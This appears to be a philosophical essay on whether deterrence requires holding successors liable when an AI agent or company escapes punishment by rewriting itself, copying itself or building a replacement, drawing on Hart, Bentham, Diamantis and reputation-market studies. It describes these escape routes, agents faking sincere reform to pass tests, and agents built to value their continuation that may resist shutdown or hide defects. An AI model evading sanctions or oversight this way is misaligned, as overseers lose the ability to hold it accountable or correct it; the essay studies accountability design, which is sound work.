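# Holding successors liable: whether deterrence requires it when a wrongdoer can change itself or build a replacement

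## How an agent could escape punishment by changing itself or building a successor

Punishment deters when a would-be wrongdoer expects to lose by doing wrong, which depends on there being someone to punish afterwards. With humans there usually is, because a person has the same body and much the same character a few days after committing a crime. But a company can sell its business to a new company and dissolve, and a computer program can copy itself, alter its own code, or write another program to take over its work. If such an agent does wrong and then changes enough, punishing the agent that remains may seem unjust, and a wrongdoer that foresees this has less to fear from the threat of punishment. Whether the remedy is to hold the later agent liable is disputed in law and moral philosophy.

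### The reservoir case

Suppose two agents draw water from one reservoir and agree that neither will take more than 100 units a month. They read the meters every three months, and an agent that has taken too much pays the other 300. In January and again in February, one agent takes 150 units and sells the extra 50 for 1 each. In March, before the meter reading, it replaces itself. The new agent runs the same pumps and controls the same account, which still holds the 100 from the sales, but it sincerely keeps agreements. It takes 100 units in March and would have taken 100 in January if it had existed then. At the end of March, the other agent reads the meter and asks for the 300.

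The creator is the agent that broke the agreement and then changed itself or built a replacement. The successor is the agent that exists after the change, in this case the one at the pumps in April. Calling it the successor leaves open whether it also inherits the creator's debts.

If the neighbour collects the 300 as a punishment, the penalty falls on an agent that never chose to cheat. If it lets the matter go, the creator's plan has worked, and other agents with the same abilities can see that the meters do not matter as long as they are gone by March.

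The case is hard because the successor is sincere. If the creator had only changed its name, it could still be punished once someone discovered the deception. Diamantis (2019), a legal scholar and philosopher, describes a commercial version in *Corporate Essence and Identity in Criminal Law*. A "corporate mastermind" induces a company to commit a crime, collects the profits, and immediately reforms the company. Diamantis presents the example as a difficulty for his own view that liability follows whatever fault in the company caused the crime, though he expects such cases to be rare.

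### Three routes of escape

The creator can change only its own aims or dispositions and keep running where it was. It keeps its assets, because nobody has transferred anything. The successor may also keep all the creator's memories, so it may remember the wrongdoing in the first person and be appalled by it. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a set of tentative theses, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) expect that engineers could directly reprogram the goals of digital minds. They add that a mind that has acquired new motives may not want to change back. The creator's reform may therefore be sincere and last after outside scrutiny ends.

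A creator could also copy itself, start the copy elsewhere and delete the original. The copy keeps the original's aims and its memory up to the moment of copying, and it keeps the assets if it holds the keys to the account. Nearly everything that made the original blameworthy is still present, so the copy's only defence is that it is a different individual. The blog Conscious Entities (2015) gives this defence to a guilty robot's program that has been copied into a new body. A creator could give its successor a stronger defence by restoring a copy saved before it formed the plan. That successor would remember no wrong and would never have formed the plan, though it would have the character that led to it. *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* raises a similar question about survival, namely whether a person restored from a backup is the same person or "a distinct but similar successor", and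 how far memories and values can diverge before the answer changes.

An agent can also build a new agent and then shut down. The new agent inherits only what its creator gives it. It may receive full notes on the scheme or none, and it has whatever aims the creator gave it. Assets are often the strongest link between the two, because a replacement without pumps or an account could not carry on the creator's work.

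There is no sharp boundary between rewriting oneself and building a successor. An agent that rewrites itself piece by piece until nothing of the old design remains has in effect built a new agent. *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a post about cooperation between AI systems, treats self-modification as the making of a successor. An agent that modifies itself must make sure the result will serve its utility function (the measure of what it wants), and it needs the same assurance about a stranger with whom it hopes to cooperate. On that view, an honest successor suits the creator at the reservoir if it keeps the pumps running for the same purposes, but not if it is so honest that it would defeat the scheme by returning the 100 unasked.

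### Diamantis's world of changeable criminals

Diamantis asks his readers to imagine human criminals with such powers. One splits into two people, only one of whom inherits the criminal taint. Another uses technology to remove every trace of a criminal disposition from his personality. A third finds an innocent person and fuses with them, with or without their consent. Diamantis thinks humans are far from being able to do these things, but companies already do the equivalent when they spin off divisions, replace their management or merge.

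*Successor Identity*, a law-review article Diamantis published the same year, illustrates the idea with Robert Louis Stevenson's Jekyll and Hyde. If Dr Jekyll split into two bodies, most people would want to know which one had Mr Hyde's psychological traits before they punished either for Hyde's murder. If Hyde forcibly fused himself with a bystander, they would ask how much of each remained. The article's notes give two corporate examples. By one account, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen tried to persuade the United States government to let it spin off its Houston office, so that prosecutors could charge only that office for shredding documents about its client Enron. The government maintained that the whole firm was responsible, and the two sides reached no agreement. Manville, facing mass asbestos claims, separately incorporated its other operations.

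Both companies were already in trouble when they reorganised, which put them in a weaker position than the reservoir creator. A merger also involves another party, which none of the three routes does. If the creator had merged in March with an honest agent from the next valley, part of the 300 would have fallen on an agent that had done nothing wrong and had its own savings.

An agent can also escape punishment without intending to. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself and calls in a cluster of cheaper agents to speed up the internet connection. Three months later, federal investigators arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. By then the cheaper agents have finished their work and no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that authorised the routing.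 Some agents last only seconds, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), which presents the same legal proposal. The threat of later punishment may have no effect on such an agent.

### Deterrence, punishment, liability and constraint

Deterrence prevents wrongs by making agents expect to lose by committing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes special deterrence (also called specific deterrence), which aims to stop the offender from repeating the wrong, from general deterrence, which is aimed at the public. In the reservoir case, special deterrence gives no reason to charge the successor in April, because the successor has no wish to cheat. Any case for charging it must rest on the effect on other agents who are watching and have not yet cheated, and on the effect that a known rule would have had on the creator in January.

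Not every burden imposed on someone is a punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Legal Punishment* (2001, revised 2026) opens by describing punishment as intended both to burden and to condemn. A parking ticket may deter, but it is only a penalty because it need not express condemnation. *Non-Paradigmatic Punishments*, by Brown Coverdale and Wringe, gives an older definition, associated with the philosophers H. L. A. Hart, Stanley Benn and Antony Flew, in which punishment is hard treatment of an offender by an appropriate authority in response to wrongdoing. Some philosophers think this definition is too loose and that punishment must include censure.

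Charging an innocent successor 300 needs a justification whether or not we call it punishment, because the successor loses the 300 either way. Under the older definition, only offenders can be punished, so the charge is not punishment and cannot be unjust punishment, but this doesn't show that the charge is justified.

Liability means being open to a burden because of a wrong, with or without blame. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) takes its example from maritime law, under which the authorities can arrest a ship and a claimant can sue the ship itself. If the owners do not appear and pay, the court can order its sale. Nobody thinks the ship is guilty, but it is in the harbour, while its owners may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. The paper concludes that a society can make an entity open to sanctions without giving it the other rights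 and duties of a person. A similar rule could let the authorities take the 300 from the successor without accusing it of anything.

A constraint is a limit that prevents future harm without expressing blame, such as a valve on the successor's pump that closes at 100 units. It closely resembles what criminal justice writers call incapacitation, the removal of an offender's power to offend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a dispute over whether incapacitation is a punitive aim at all. The valve would prevent nothing if the successor already stopped at 100 units. It would be useful only if the neighbour were unsure what kind of successor it faced.

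### The identity principle

Diamantis uses the term "identity principle" for the rule that the person who committed a crime, and no one else, may be punished for it. He prefaces the argument in *Successor Identity* with the American judge Robert Jackson's line that guilt is "personal and not inheritable". The apparent exceptions fit the rule, because parents who answer for a child's crime are tried for their own failure to supervise, and accomplices are tried for their own agreement or encouragement.

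The principle applies only to punishment. Diamantis expressly excludes restitution to victims from his argument, so a successor that cites the principle to avoid the 300 penalty has not shown that it may keep the 100 from the sales.

It also assumes we can tell whether two agents are the same. Courts can identify human defendants by fingerprints and DNA, which change very little over a lifetime, but a rewritten program has no such marker. Bostrom and Shulman observe that the law already holds a person at one stage of life responsible for what they did at an earlier stage. Because related AI instances can resemble one another more closely than a person at sixty resembles themselves at twenty, Bostrom and Shulman infer that such instances may share responsibility. If they are right, an agent that copies itself and deletes the original has probably not escaped the identity principle. An agent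 built from scratch has a much stronger claim to be a different agent.

### Four kinds of successor

The route matters less than what comes out at the end of it. Successors differ in what they know, what they go on doing and what they hold:

- A successor may knowingly continue the plan. It has read the creator's notes, takes 100 units until the meter reading is over, and means to go back to 150 in April.
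- A successor may continue the plan unknowingly. The creator has left it a standing order to deliver water every week from a storage tank, and it does not know that the creator filled the tank by cheating.
- A successor may only hold the gains. The 100 is in its account, it has taken up some other business, and it has no part in the plan and no view about it.
- A successor may reject the wrong and keep the rules from then on. This is the cooperative successor.

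A cooperative successor can also hold gains, as the one at the reservoir does. What it should hand back is a separate question from whether anyone may blame it. The knowing continuer is the easiest to deal with because, like an accomplice, it has done wrong itself. But outsiders may struggle to tell the kinds of successor apart. A knowing continuer and a cooperative successor draw exactly the same amount of water until the meter reading is over. If a rule spares only sincere successors, all the others have a reason to pretend to be sincere.

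### Two claims and three questions

One view is that deterrence requires holding successors liable. An agent that can replace itself can always escape a penalty by creating a successor, so the threat of punishment won't deter it unless the penalty also applies to the successor. The opposing view is that it is wrong to punish a successor for a choice it didn't make, however much this would deter wrongdoing.

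The two claims do not strictly contradict each other. Hart distinguished why a society should punish at all from whom it may punish and how much. Someone can believe that the purpose of punishment is deterrence and that only the wrongdoer may be punished, and accept that some creators will escape. The conflict becomes serious for anyone who thinks that the loss of deterrence would be intolerable and that no milder measure could make up for it.

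Successor liability may not deter a creator that decides in January, because somebody else will pay in April. Diamantis holds that punishment deters potential criminals only if they suffer it themselves, in which case the threat would be worthless here. Arbel and colleagues use a different condition, that a competent agent will refrain if the sanction, on balance, impedes its goal. They too warn that a sanction on the wrong AI leaves the wrongdoer undeterred, but a sanction on a successor that shares the creator's goal can impede that goal even though the creator doesn't suffer it. If both want the pumps to go on watering a particular valley, taking 300 from the successor sets the goal back as much as taking 300 from the creator. If the creator wanted only to spend the 100 in February, the threat would not deter it.

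It is harder to show that deterrence requires holding successors liable than that doing so helps. The two agents could instead have read the meters every week. Each could also have deposited a bond of 300 with a third party before drawing any water, to be forfeited if the readings were too high. Building a replacement in March would not have recovered the creator's money. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that sanctions against groups of minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a collective goal might have to target the group's goals or whoever created the minds. Sanctioning the creators would spare the created minds, but it would work only if the creators still existed and could be reached.

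Whether successor liability deters wrongdoing doesn't settle whether it is just. It might be the only rule that would have stopped the creator in January and still wrong the agent that is at the pumps in April. It might also be fair to charge a successor that had read the notes and meant to resume what the creator had been doing, even if this deterred nobody because the creator never cared what happened to its successor.

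## The case that deterrence requires holding successors liable

The argument for holding successors liable rests on how the prospect of liability would have affected the creator at the reservoir in January, when it was deciding whether to cheat. It does not depend on the successor deserving to be held liable in April. Its defenders have to show that a creator will cheat if it expects its successor to escape liability, that it will not cheat if it expects its successor to be held liable, and that nothing milder would stop it.

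### The premises

Set out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. An agent does wrong when it expects to gain more by the wrong than it expects to lose.
2. A sanction adds to the expected loss only if it will fall on the agent itself or set back something the agent cares about.
3. The agent can replace itself before anyone detects the wrong, and a replacement costs less than the wrong brings in.
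4. The rule in force exempts successors, or at least sincere ones, and the agent knows this when it decides.
5. The agent cares enough about its successor, or about what its successor will go on to do, that a sanction on the successor would outweigh the gain.
6. Nothing else that the other agents could do would make the wrong unprofitable.

If an agent can easily replace itself and knows its successor will be exempt from liability, it will commit the wrong. A harsher sanction won't deter it, because no one will ever bear the sanction. Making the successor liable restores the threat if the agent cares enough about what comes after it. But deterrence requires successor liability only if every other remedy fails.

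The argument applies even to honest successors. Exempting sincere successors gives a dishonest creator a reason to make its successor as honest as it can, because the successor's honesty protects the money. The rule also need not lead to much punishment, because creators who believe the threat and care enough about their successors don't cheat.

### Illustrative numbers

The figures are illustrative. Suppose the two agents at the reservoir now toss a coin at the end of each quarter and read the meters only if it lands heads. Cheating still gains 100 and the sanction is still 300, but the probability of detection is 0.5. Building a successor costs 10.

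If the creator cannot escape, it expects to lose 150 (a one-half chance of a 300 sanction) for a gain of 100, so cheating leaves it 50 worse off on average. If it can build a successor that the rule exempts, it spends 10 building it and keeps 90 whether or not the cheating is detected. Raising the sanction to 3,000 would still leave it with 90.

If the successor is liable, it can expect to lose 150, but this matters to the creator only as far as the creator cares about the successor. A weight, *w*, measures how much it cares. At a weight of 1, the creator counts a loss to the successor or its aims as fully as its own, and at 0 it ignores the loss. Cheating is therefore worth 90 − 150*w* to the creator. This is zero when *w* is 0.6, so the rule deters only creators with a weight above 0.6. A creator with a weight of 0.8 expects to lose 30 by cheating, while one with a weight of 0.3 expects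 to gain 45.

In general, the threshold is the gain minus the cost of a successor, divided by the product of the probability of detection and the sanction. Doubling the sanction to 600 therefore halves the threshold to 0.3. But no sanction, however large, deters a creator whose weight is 0, so the argument fails for that creator.

All this assumes that the creator spends the 100 on itself before it goes. If it leaves the whole sum to the successor, it weights the gain by *w* too, and cheating is worth 100*w* − 150*w* − 10, which is negative at every weight. If it spends half and leaves half, the threshold is 0.4. So the more of the money the creator means to leave to its successor, the better successor liability deters it.

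A population of creators will probably contain both sorts. Suppose there are a hundred creators, with weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all of them spend their gains first. If successors are exempt, all hundred cheat. If successors are liable for 300, the 40 creators with weights above 0.6 are deterred and the other 60 cheat. The coin exposes about half of the 60, so 30 successors pay 300 each. At a sanction of 900, only 20 creators cheat and ten successors pay 900 each. Successors pay 9,000 in total under either sanction, but the higher one prevents twice as many wrongs. In both cases, the successors that pay are the ones whose creators cared least about them.

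The argument also depends heavily on there being no other remedy. If a successor cost more than 100 to build, escape would lose money and successor liability would add nothing. A one-in-three chance of catching the creator before it changed would also be enough to deter it, since it would then expect to lose 100 itself. Bonds or the recovery of gains might also work. The claim that deterrence *requires* successor liability is therefore most plausible where replacement is cheap and detection comes late.

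### What a sanction has to hinder

A creator can value its successor highly without being fond of it, for example because the successor will run the pumps that water a valley. If the creator cares only about keeping the valley watered, a fine that cuts into the pumps' budget can deter it, but a sanction that makes the successor miserable and leaves the pumps running cannot. The reverse is true if the creator is attached to its successor and doesn't care about the valley. Whoever sets the sanction has to know which of these the creator cares about, because a sanction that is severe for the successor may not deter the creator.

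This also affects what kind of successor a creator will build. A creator that cares about the valley will prefer a successor that keeps that purpose and drops only the dishonesty, and a sanction on that successor sets back the creator's aims. The creator could escape blame by building an agent with entirely different purposes, since a sanction on that agent would not hinder the creator's aims. But it would then have abandoned the valley.

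Arbel and colleagues argue that penalties can work on an AI agent as long as it is goal-oriented, in the sense that it behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs. They are answering the objection that penalties work on humans by frustrating their desires, frightening them and causing them pain, none of which happens to an AI agent. When they write that an AI "wants" something, they mean only that it is goal-oriented in this sense. The weight a creator puts on its successor can also be defined by behavior, as high if the creator's choices change a good deal when the successor's prospects change.

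*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) is more doubtful, arguing that most deployed AI systems have no lasting preferences about their own future. A call to a language model often carries nothing over from the previous call unless developers build in some continuity, which then usually belongs to the surrounding infrastructure. If so, a threat to such a system's self-interest cannot deter it. This only partly weakens the argument, because a system with no interest in its own survival may still pursue a goal across many steps, and a sanction can hinder that goal. But a system with no goal that outlasts its task gives almost no weight to what happens to its successor.

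Developers could try to raise the weight by building agents that care strongly about their own continuation. Such agents would be easier to threaten, but the same paper warns against building them because they may resist shutdown or hide their defects to keep their authority.

### Punishing those whom no threat could have stopped

Penalizing the 30 successors in the illustration looks like a pure waste. The threat did not stop their creators, and it could not have influenced the successors, which did not exist when the creators cheated. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham gave the classic statement of why such punishment is wrong. He held that "all punishment in itself is evil", and that a society may inflict it only to exclude some greater evil. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, he lists cases in which punishment cannot do this. The law may have been made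 after the act, or never announced. The offender may be an infant, insane or drunk, may not know what they are doing, or may face some danger worse than the penalty. Someone else may even have pushed the offender's hand. The threat of punishment could not have prevented any of these acts, so punishing them only adds suffering. The same reasoning extends easily to a successor that chose nothing, although Bentham does not list that case.

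Hart, in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, calls this theory the "economy of threats" and finds a gap in it. Even if no threat can influence a certain class of people, punishing them may still be useful, because some other people offend in the hope of passing as members of that class if caught. Defendants often falsely plead that they lost consciousness or were in some other abnormal state, and they sometimes succeed because such pleas are hard to disprove. If the law had no exemptions, some of the people who now take that chance might not offend. Gardner (2008), in *H.L.A. Hart’s Punishment and Responsibility*, considers this reply decisive and repeats Hart's description of Bentham's inference that punishing such people is useless as a "spectacular non sequitur".

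In his reply, Hart allows that a system with excuses might be the most efficient one, and objects only that this is neither obvious nor necessarily true. He defends excuses as fair to the individual, even if they weaken deterrence somewhat.

If the rule exempts only sincere successors, a creator can pretend to be one instead of building a cooperative successor. It can change its name, announce that it has reformed and carry on as before. Suppose the disguise costs 10, as a real successor does. When the coin lands heads, the neighbour tests the agent at the pumps for sincerity. If the test exposes half of all pretenders, a pretender expects to lose 75, a quarter of 300, and still comes out ahead. The test has to expose more than 60% of pretenders to make pretending unprofitable. How much the creator cares about a successor doesn't affect this calculation, because the pretender is the creator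 itself and would pay the whole 300. Liability for every successor, sincere or not, would deter a pretender even if it cared about nobody else.

How good such a test could be depends on what it has to establish. Hart observes that some mental facts are much easier to prove than others. It is fairly simple to show that someone had no control of their muscles, somewhat harder to show that they did not know a gun was loaded, and much harder to show that passion had deprived them of self-control. The harder the fact is to prove, the more courts rely on the person's own account, and the more cautious they are. Something similar probably holds at the reservoir. The neighbour can easily find out whether the new agent holds the keys to the account, and the files may show whether it has read the creator's notes. But whether the agent sincerely rejects what it read is a question about its future conduct,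 and until the next dry summer the neighbour may have little evidence except what the agent says.

Another difference from the human case strengthens the argument for successor liability. The legal scholar Glanville Williams, whom Hart quotes, tried to defend Bentham's position on the insane by arguing that scientific tests can identify the mentally deranged as a class, so exempting them leaves the threat to everyone else intact. As Hart explains the point, ordinary criminals cannot bring themselves within the exemption. A creator can do so by building a successor that really belongs to the exempt class. Even a perfect test of sincerity would therefore catch only the creators that pretended to have replaced themselves, not those that really had.

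### Why newcomers pay when names are free

Economists have studied a simpler form of the escape, in which the agent changes only its name. The internet made this easy. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, cite a newspaper report of a woman who invented an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found out and drove her away, she joined other groups, claiming other troubles.

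In their model, many players meet in random pairs each round. Each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both defect, each gets 0. After every round, some players leave for good and the same number of new ones arrive. Everyone can look up the past moves made under any name. But a player can drop its name at the start of any round and take a new one for free, and nobody can then tell it from a real newcomer.

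If players had to keep their names, punishing known defectors would be enough to deter cheating. Everyone would cooperate with newcomers and with players in good standing, and defect for one round against anyone who had just broken this rule. A cheat would gain 1 by defecting (2 instead of 1), but would lose 2 in the next round, when it would have to cooperate with a partner that defected (-1 instead of 1). Cheating would therefore leave a player no better off as long as it had at least an even chance of still being in the game for the next round.

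This fails immediately if players can change names freely. The cheat takes its 2, changes its name, and meets a partner that cooperates with it as a newcomer, so it can collect 2 in every round. The punishment still applies to the old name, but nobody will use that name again. Exempting successors from liability has the same effect in the reservoir case.

One answer is for everyone to defect forever after anyone defects once. No player would want to trigger this, so in theory everyone cooperates. But one accidental defection or one malicious player would end all cooperation, and in a large population someone defects by accident in almost every round.

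A sturdier arrangement makes newcomers "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets an established player in good standing, the newcomer cooperates and the established player defects, just often enough to make a fresh start unattractive. A player that cheats and changes its name is treated as a newcomer again, so it keeps its old name and behaves. Friedman and Resnick describe milder versions in ordinary trade. Established sellers on eBay might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and when people traded playing cards online, the one without a reputation had to send their card first.

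The dues somewhat reduce everyone's average payoff. When an established player defects on a newcomer, the pair gets a total of 1 instead of 2. If a tenth of the players leave after each round, the average payoff in a large population with few mistakes falls from 1 to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better. Established players must be so much better off than newcomers that they have no reason to cheat and return as newcomers. The least wasteful way to create that gap is to transfer some of the newcomers' payoff to established players, because the alternatives destroy more than they transfer.

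Players could also demand dues only after a round in which somebody had cheated. This would spare many newcomers in a small group, but in a large one somebody cheats or makes a mistake in nearly every round, so newcomers would almost always owe dues. Players in the model have to penalize even honest mistakes, because otherwise deliberate cheats would claim to have made mistakes too. Hart used the same reasoning against Bentham, although the model involves no courts or blame.

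The model does support burdening agents that have done nothing wrong. Genuine newcomers pay dues even though, as Friedman and Resnick acknowledge, punishing them seems wasteful. But the model supports only part of the argument for successor liability. Every newcomer pays dues because nobody can tell which of them used to be cheats. The neighbour at the reservoir can see which agent took over the pumps, so it could charge the successors of cheats and leave other newcomers alone. The model also keeps the same player behind the new name, which in effect fixes the weight on the successor at 1. If a player could cheat, leave and send in a stranger, the dues would deter it only to the extent that it cared about the stranger.

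### A laboratory market in which sellers could start afresh

In theory, then, distrust of newcomers can deter wrongdoing if it is severe enough. Wibral (2014), in *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems*, tested whether real buyers would distrust newcomers that much. The 288 participants, all undergraduates in Bonn, played as buyers or sellers for up to 20 rounds. In each round, buyer and seller both started with 10 units, and the buyer could send any of theirs to the seller. The experimenter tripled whatever the buyer sent, and the seller decided how much to give back. The buyer then rated the seller as good, neutral or bad.

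Wibral compared three markets, running eight sessions of 12 people for each. In the first, ratings stayed with the seller. In the second, sellers could erase their ratings at no cost before any round and appear to the next buyer as "new". The third had no ratings. Some participants joined only in later rounds, so that a seller labelled "new" might really be new.

| Average per round | Ratings stay with the seller | Seller can erase ratings | No ratings |
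|---|---|---|---|
| Sent by the buyer, out of 10 | 7.04 | 6.00 | 5.16 |
| Buyer's return on what it sent | 61% | 36% | 16% |
| Buyer's earnings | 14.49 | 12.33 | 11.07 |
| Seller's earnings | 19.58 | 19.67 | 19.25 |

In Wibral's experiment, buyers sent less when sellers could erase their ratings, and they got a smaller share back. The evidence that buyers sent less is fairly weak, with a p-value of 0.09 in a comparison of session averages. For the smaller share returned, the p-value was 0.06 on the same test and 0.02 in a regression. Sellers as a group earned about the same in both markets, so buyers bore the whole loss.

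Sellers used the escape much as the theory predicts. They erased their ratings in 28% of the rounds in which they could. In 63% of those cases the seller had exactly one more bad rating than good, and 86% of the sellers who reached that point erased their ratings. As a result, 90% of the sellers labelled "new" after the opening round were old sellers who had erased their ratings. Buyers who trusted these old sellers lost 10% on average, while buyers who trusted genuine newcomers earned a return of 40%.

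Buyers sent "new" sellers 4.88 on average, against 7.38 in the market where the label could be trusted. But a seller with one more bad rating than good received only 3.29, so erasing that record was still profitable. Sellers with mostly bad ratings earned 20.74 per round in this market, while sellers with mostly good ones earned 18.39. Where ratings stayed with the seller, the two groups earned about the same. In Friedman and Resnick's model, a penalty on newcomers sustains cooperation, but the penalty here was too small. Given what newcomers returned, buyers would have earned more by sending them nothing, though this would also have penalized the one in ten who was really new.

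This is good evidence that an easy escape from a bad record makes some people behave worse, because the two markets differed only in whether sellers could erase their ratings. It is weaker evidence about successors. A seller who erased a record was still the same student in the same cubicle and kept the same earnings, so the experiment tested a change of name, not a change of character. Trust did not collapse either, and buyers still made a profit on average. Some sellers did not seem to be calculating at all, and the premise that agents do wrong whenever it pays is false of people like them. Of the 34 sellers who received money in the final round of the market with erasable ratings, 11 gave the buyer a return of 50% or more, although no later buyer would ever see their rating.

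### Making the record follow the agent

If the trouble is that wrongdoers can easily start over under a new name, one remedy is to charge a fee for each name. Friedman and Resnick consider this, but when players differ in wealth, a fee high enough to deter the rich keeps out the poor. They prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. A trusted intermediary issues each player a single name for a given market, using an encryption method that keeps it from learning which name belongs to whom. Players distrust anyone who declines such a name, but they can cooperate with other newcomers and punish only known defectors, so newcomers no longer have to accept poor treatment at first. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) addresses the same problem in markets for AI agents, where an agent can build a valuable reputation and still abandon it after misconduct. The paper sets out conditions under which reputation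 alone is not enough and shows how financial penalties can change the agent's incentives.

A permanent name stops an agent from returning under a new identity, but the agent can still escape its record by building a successor, unless the record passes to that successor. Leibo and colleagues describe two ways of arranging this for AI agents. A blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, could permanently record which agent created which, or a community of agents could treat a new agent as sharing its creator's reputation. Leibo and colleagues leave open whether an operator under sanction should be able to create "new" agents at all. Under either arrangement, the honest successor at the reservoir would partly answer for January even if nobody charged it the 300, because its neighbours would trade with it on the terms they offer a cheat until it had built up its own record.

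## The case against punishing a successor that chose nothing

The successor at the reservoir had no part in the cheating, so only the effect on others could justify charging it 300 as a punishment. Philosophers of punishment have given several reasons why that effect isn't enough, though some reasons protect the successor more than others.

### What the successor deserves

As Gardner explains retributivism, wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to their guilt, and guilt is a relation between a wrongdoer and a wrong that the same wrongdoer has already committed. On this view, an agent built in March is not guilty of taking the water in January.

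A successor built from scratch has a complete defense because it did not commit the wrong, whatever its character. Kaiserman, in *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?*, separates several meanings of "innocent", one of which is that a person's present state of mind is blameless. Courts rightly punish some people who are innocent in that sense, such as a burglar who has sincerely repented but still committed the burglary. An agent that has only rewritten its own motives may be in the burglar's position, unless blame fades as character changes.

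Kaiserman mainly asks whether it could ever be right to punish someone before the crime. In his example, a sheriff knows that Algy will speed tomorrow and that it will be impossible to punish him afterwards, so he jails Algy tonight. Kaiserman finds nothing wrong with this in principle, and he doubts that people can deserve praise or punishment only for what they have already done. A soldier who volunteers for a suicide mission, for example, may deserve praise before setting out. On one theory of desert, the good and bad in someone's whole life should match their virtue and vice, so the date of a punishment is irrelevant. But even these views base what someone deserves on that person alone. Algy goes to jail for his own speeding, and the argument doesn't justify jailing anyone else for it. The successor's life began in March and includes no cheating.

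Gardner describes two newer kinds of retributivism. In the first, punishment takes back an ill-gotten gain, or a liberty that the wrongdoer had no right to take. This gives a reason to take the 100 that the successor holds from the sales, but not to take 300. In the second, punishment expresses a judgment of guilt. Punishing the successor would express a false judgment, and the successor already condemns what its creator did.

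The weakness of all these arguments is that they rely on desert, which many people reject. Hart thought suffering is always bad in itself, even when the guilty suffer, and Tadros agrees in *The justification of punishment*. If nobody deserves to suffer, neither does the creator, and we need some other reason to spare the successor.

### A fair opportunity to avoid the penalty

Hart held that the law should punish only people who, when they acted, had the normal capacities to obey it and a fair opportunity to use them. This principle protects the innocent without relying on desert. Mayr (2014), in *Hart, Punishment and Excusing Conditions*, stresses that it rests on individual freedom and has nothing to do with moral blame.

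Hart describes the law as a "choosing system", in which people can find out the legal consequences of their actions before deciding what to do. He compares excuses in criminal law with the rules on wills, contracts and marriages. A court may set aside a contract signed by mistake or under a threat, because enforcing it would not give effect to a real choice. Punishing someone for an accident is wrong for a similar reason.

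He then imagines a criminal law without excuses, in which anyone who collided with another person could go to jail. People could no longer predict with much confidence whether they would be punished, and their choices would have less influence on what happened to them. Some would be punished without having had any satisfaction from breaking the law.

The successor is worse off than the people in Hart's thought experiment, who can at least stay at home if they fear jail for an accidental collision. The successor could neither foresee the penalty in January nor do anything to avoid it. It gained nothing from the cheating if the creator spent the 100, and at most 100 if that sum is still in the account.

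Hart's principle applies even where the law is bad. His example, quoted in notes on Hart from Pomona College, is Nazi laws that forbade people to help the sick of some racial group. Punishing people who had not broken such a law would have been a further injustice. The successor could therefore object to the penalty even if the limit of 100 units was foolish.

The principle has exceptions. Some laws impose strict liability, so a dairy may have to pay a fine for selling adulterated milk even if it took proper care and didn't know about the adulteration. Hart notes that such offences are mostly petty and that critics find them odious. A defender of successor liability could compare the 300 to such a fine, but the dairy chose to sell milk under a rule it could have looked up, and it could have gone into another business.

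Gardner reports that Hart would let a society break the rule against punishing the innocent in extreme cases, but only if it recognized that it was giving up something different in kind from the safety it gained. Hart's principle therefore makes successor liability hard to justify but doesn't rule it out.

### Why vicarious liability is a poor parallel

The law often makes one party pay for another's wrong, which can look like a precedent for charging the successor. The most familiar example is vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit at work. If an employee at the pumps takes too much water, the employer may owe the 300 even if it knew nothing.

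But an employer can choose its employees carefully, read the meters every week and dismiss anyone who cheats. Suppose weekly readings cost 20 and reduce the chance of overdrawing from one in two to one in twenty. The employer's expected penalty then falls from 150 to 15, which leaves it 115 better off after paying for the readings. The threat of liability gives the employer a reason to supervise, and supervising gives it a way to avoid the penalty, which is roughly what Hart's principle requires. The successor has no such way to avoid the penalty, because nothing it does in April can change the fact that its creator overdrew in January.

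Some employers do everything they reasonably can and still have to pay. Even they chose to employ someone, and they profit from the work.

Vicarious liability would be a better model for holding creators responsible for their successors. A creator can test the agent it is building and decide whether to give it control of the pumps. Holding the successor liable for what its creator did is more like holding an employee hired in March liable for what the firm did in January.

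### Using the successor to influence others

If the neighbour takes the 300 as a deterrent, it harms one agent to change what other agents will do. Many philosophers think it is usually wrong to use someone as a means in this way, however useful the result.

Tadros has to take this objection seriously because he thinks both that deterrence is what justifies punishment and that people have a right not to be harmed for the greater good. He reconciles these views by arguing that wrongdoers acquire duties to protect others, and that the state may impose on them a burden they already have a duty to bear.

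Walen (2012), reviewing Tadros's book *The Ends of Harm*, summarizes its argument. Someone who has hired a hit man must stop the killing, even if this means stepping between the hit man and the victim, and other people may force him to do so. If it is too late to prevent the harm, he must make it up to the victim as best he can, for example by protecting the victim from future attacks. Offenders can also help to protect each other's victims. An offender can provide this protection by accepting a punishment that deters other criminals, and the state may force him to accept it.

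All this begins with the offender's own breach of duty. In an example from Ferzan's *Rethinking The Ends of Harm*, a gunman has to jump in front of the bullet he fired, but the successor has done nothing comparable. Tadros argues in *Response to Blumenson* (2015) that a person loses the right not to be used for some end only if they have a duty to serve that end, or would have one if they were able to serve it. He suggests that wrongdoers may acquire such duties because they could have avoided them, or because they can redeem themselves by carrying them out. Neither reason applies to an agent that did nothing and had no chance to prevent anything.

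This protection has a gap. In *Innocence lost*, Tomlin (2017) imagines terrorists who hate an innocent woman, Ruth, and threaten an atrocity unless the government imprisons her for a month. Tadros accepts that people have duties of rescue. Someone who could save a life while suffering only a few bruises must do so, and others may force them to. Tomlin concludes that Ruth has a duty to go to prison, and that Tadros's theory allows the government to punish her even though it knows she is innocent.

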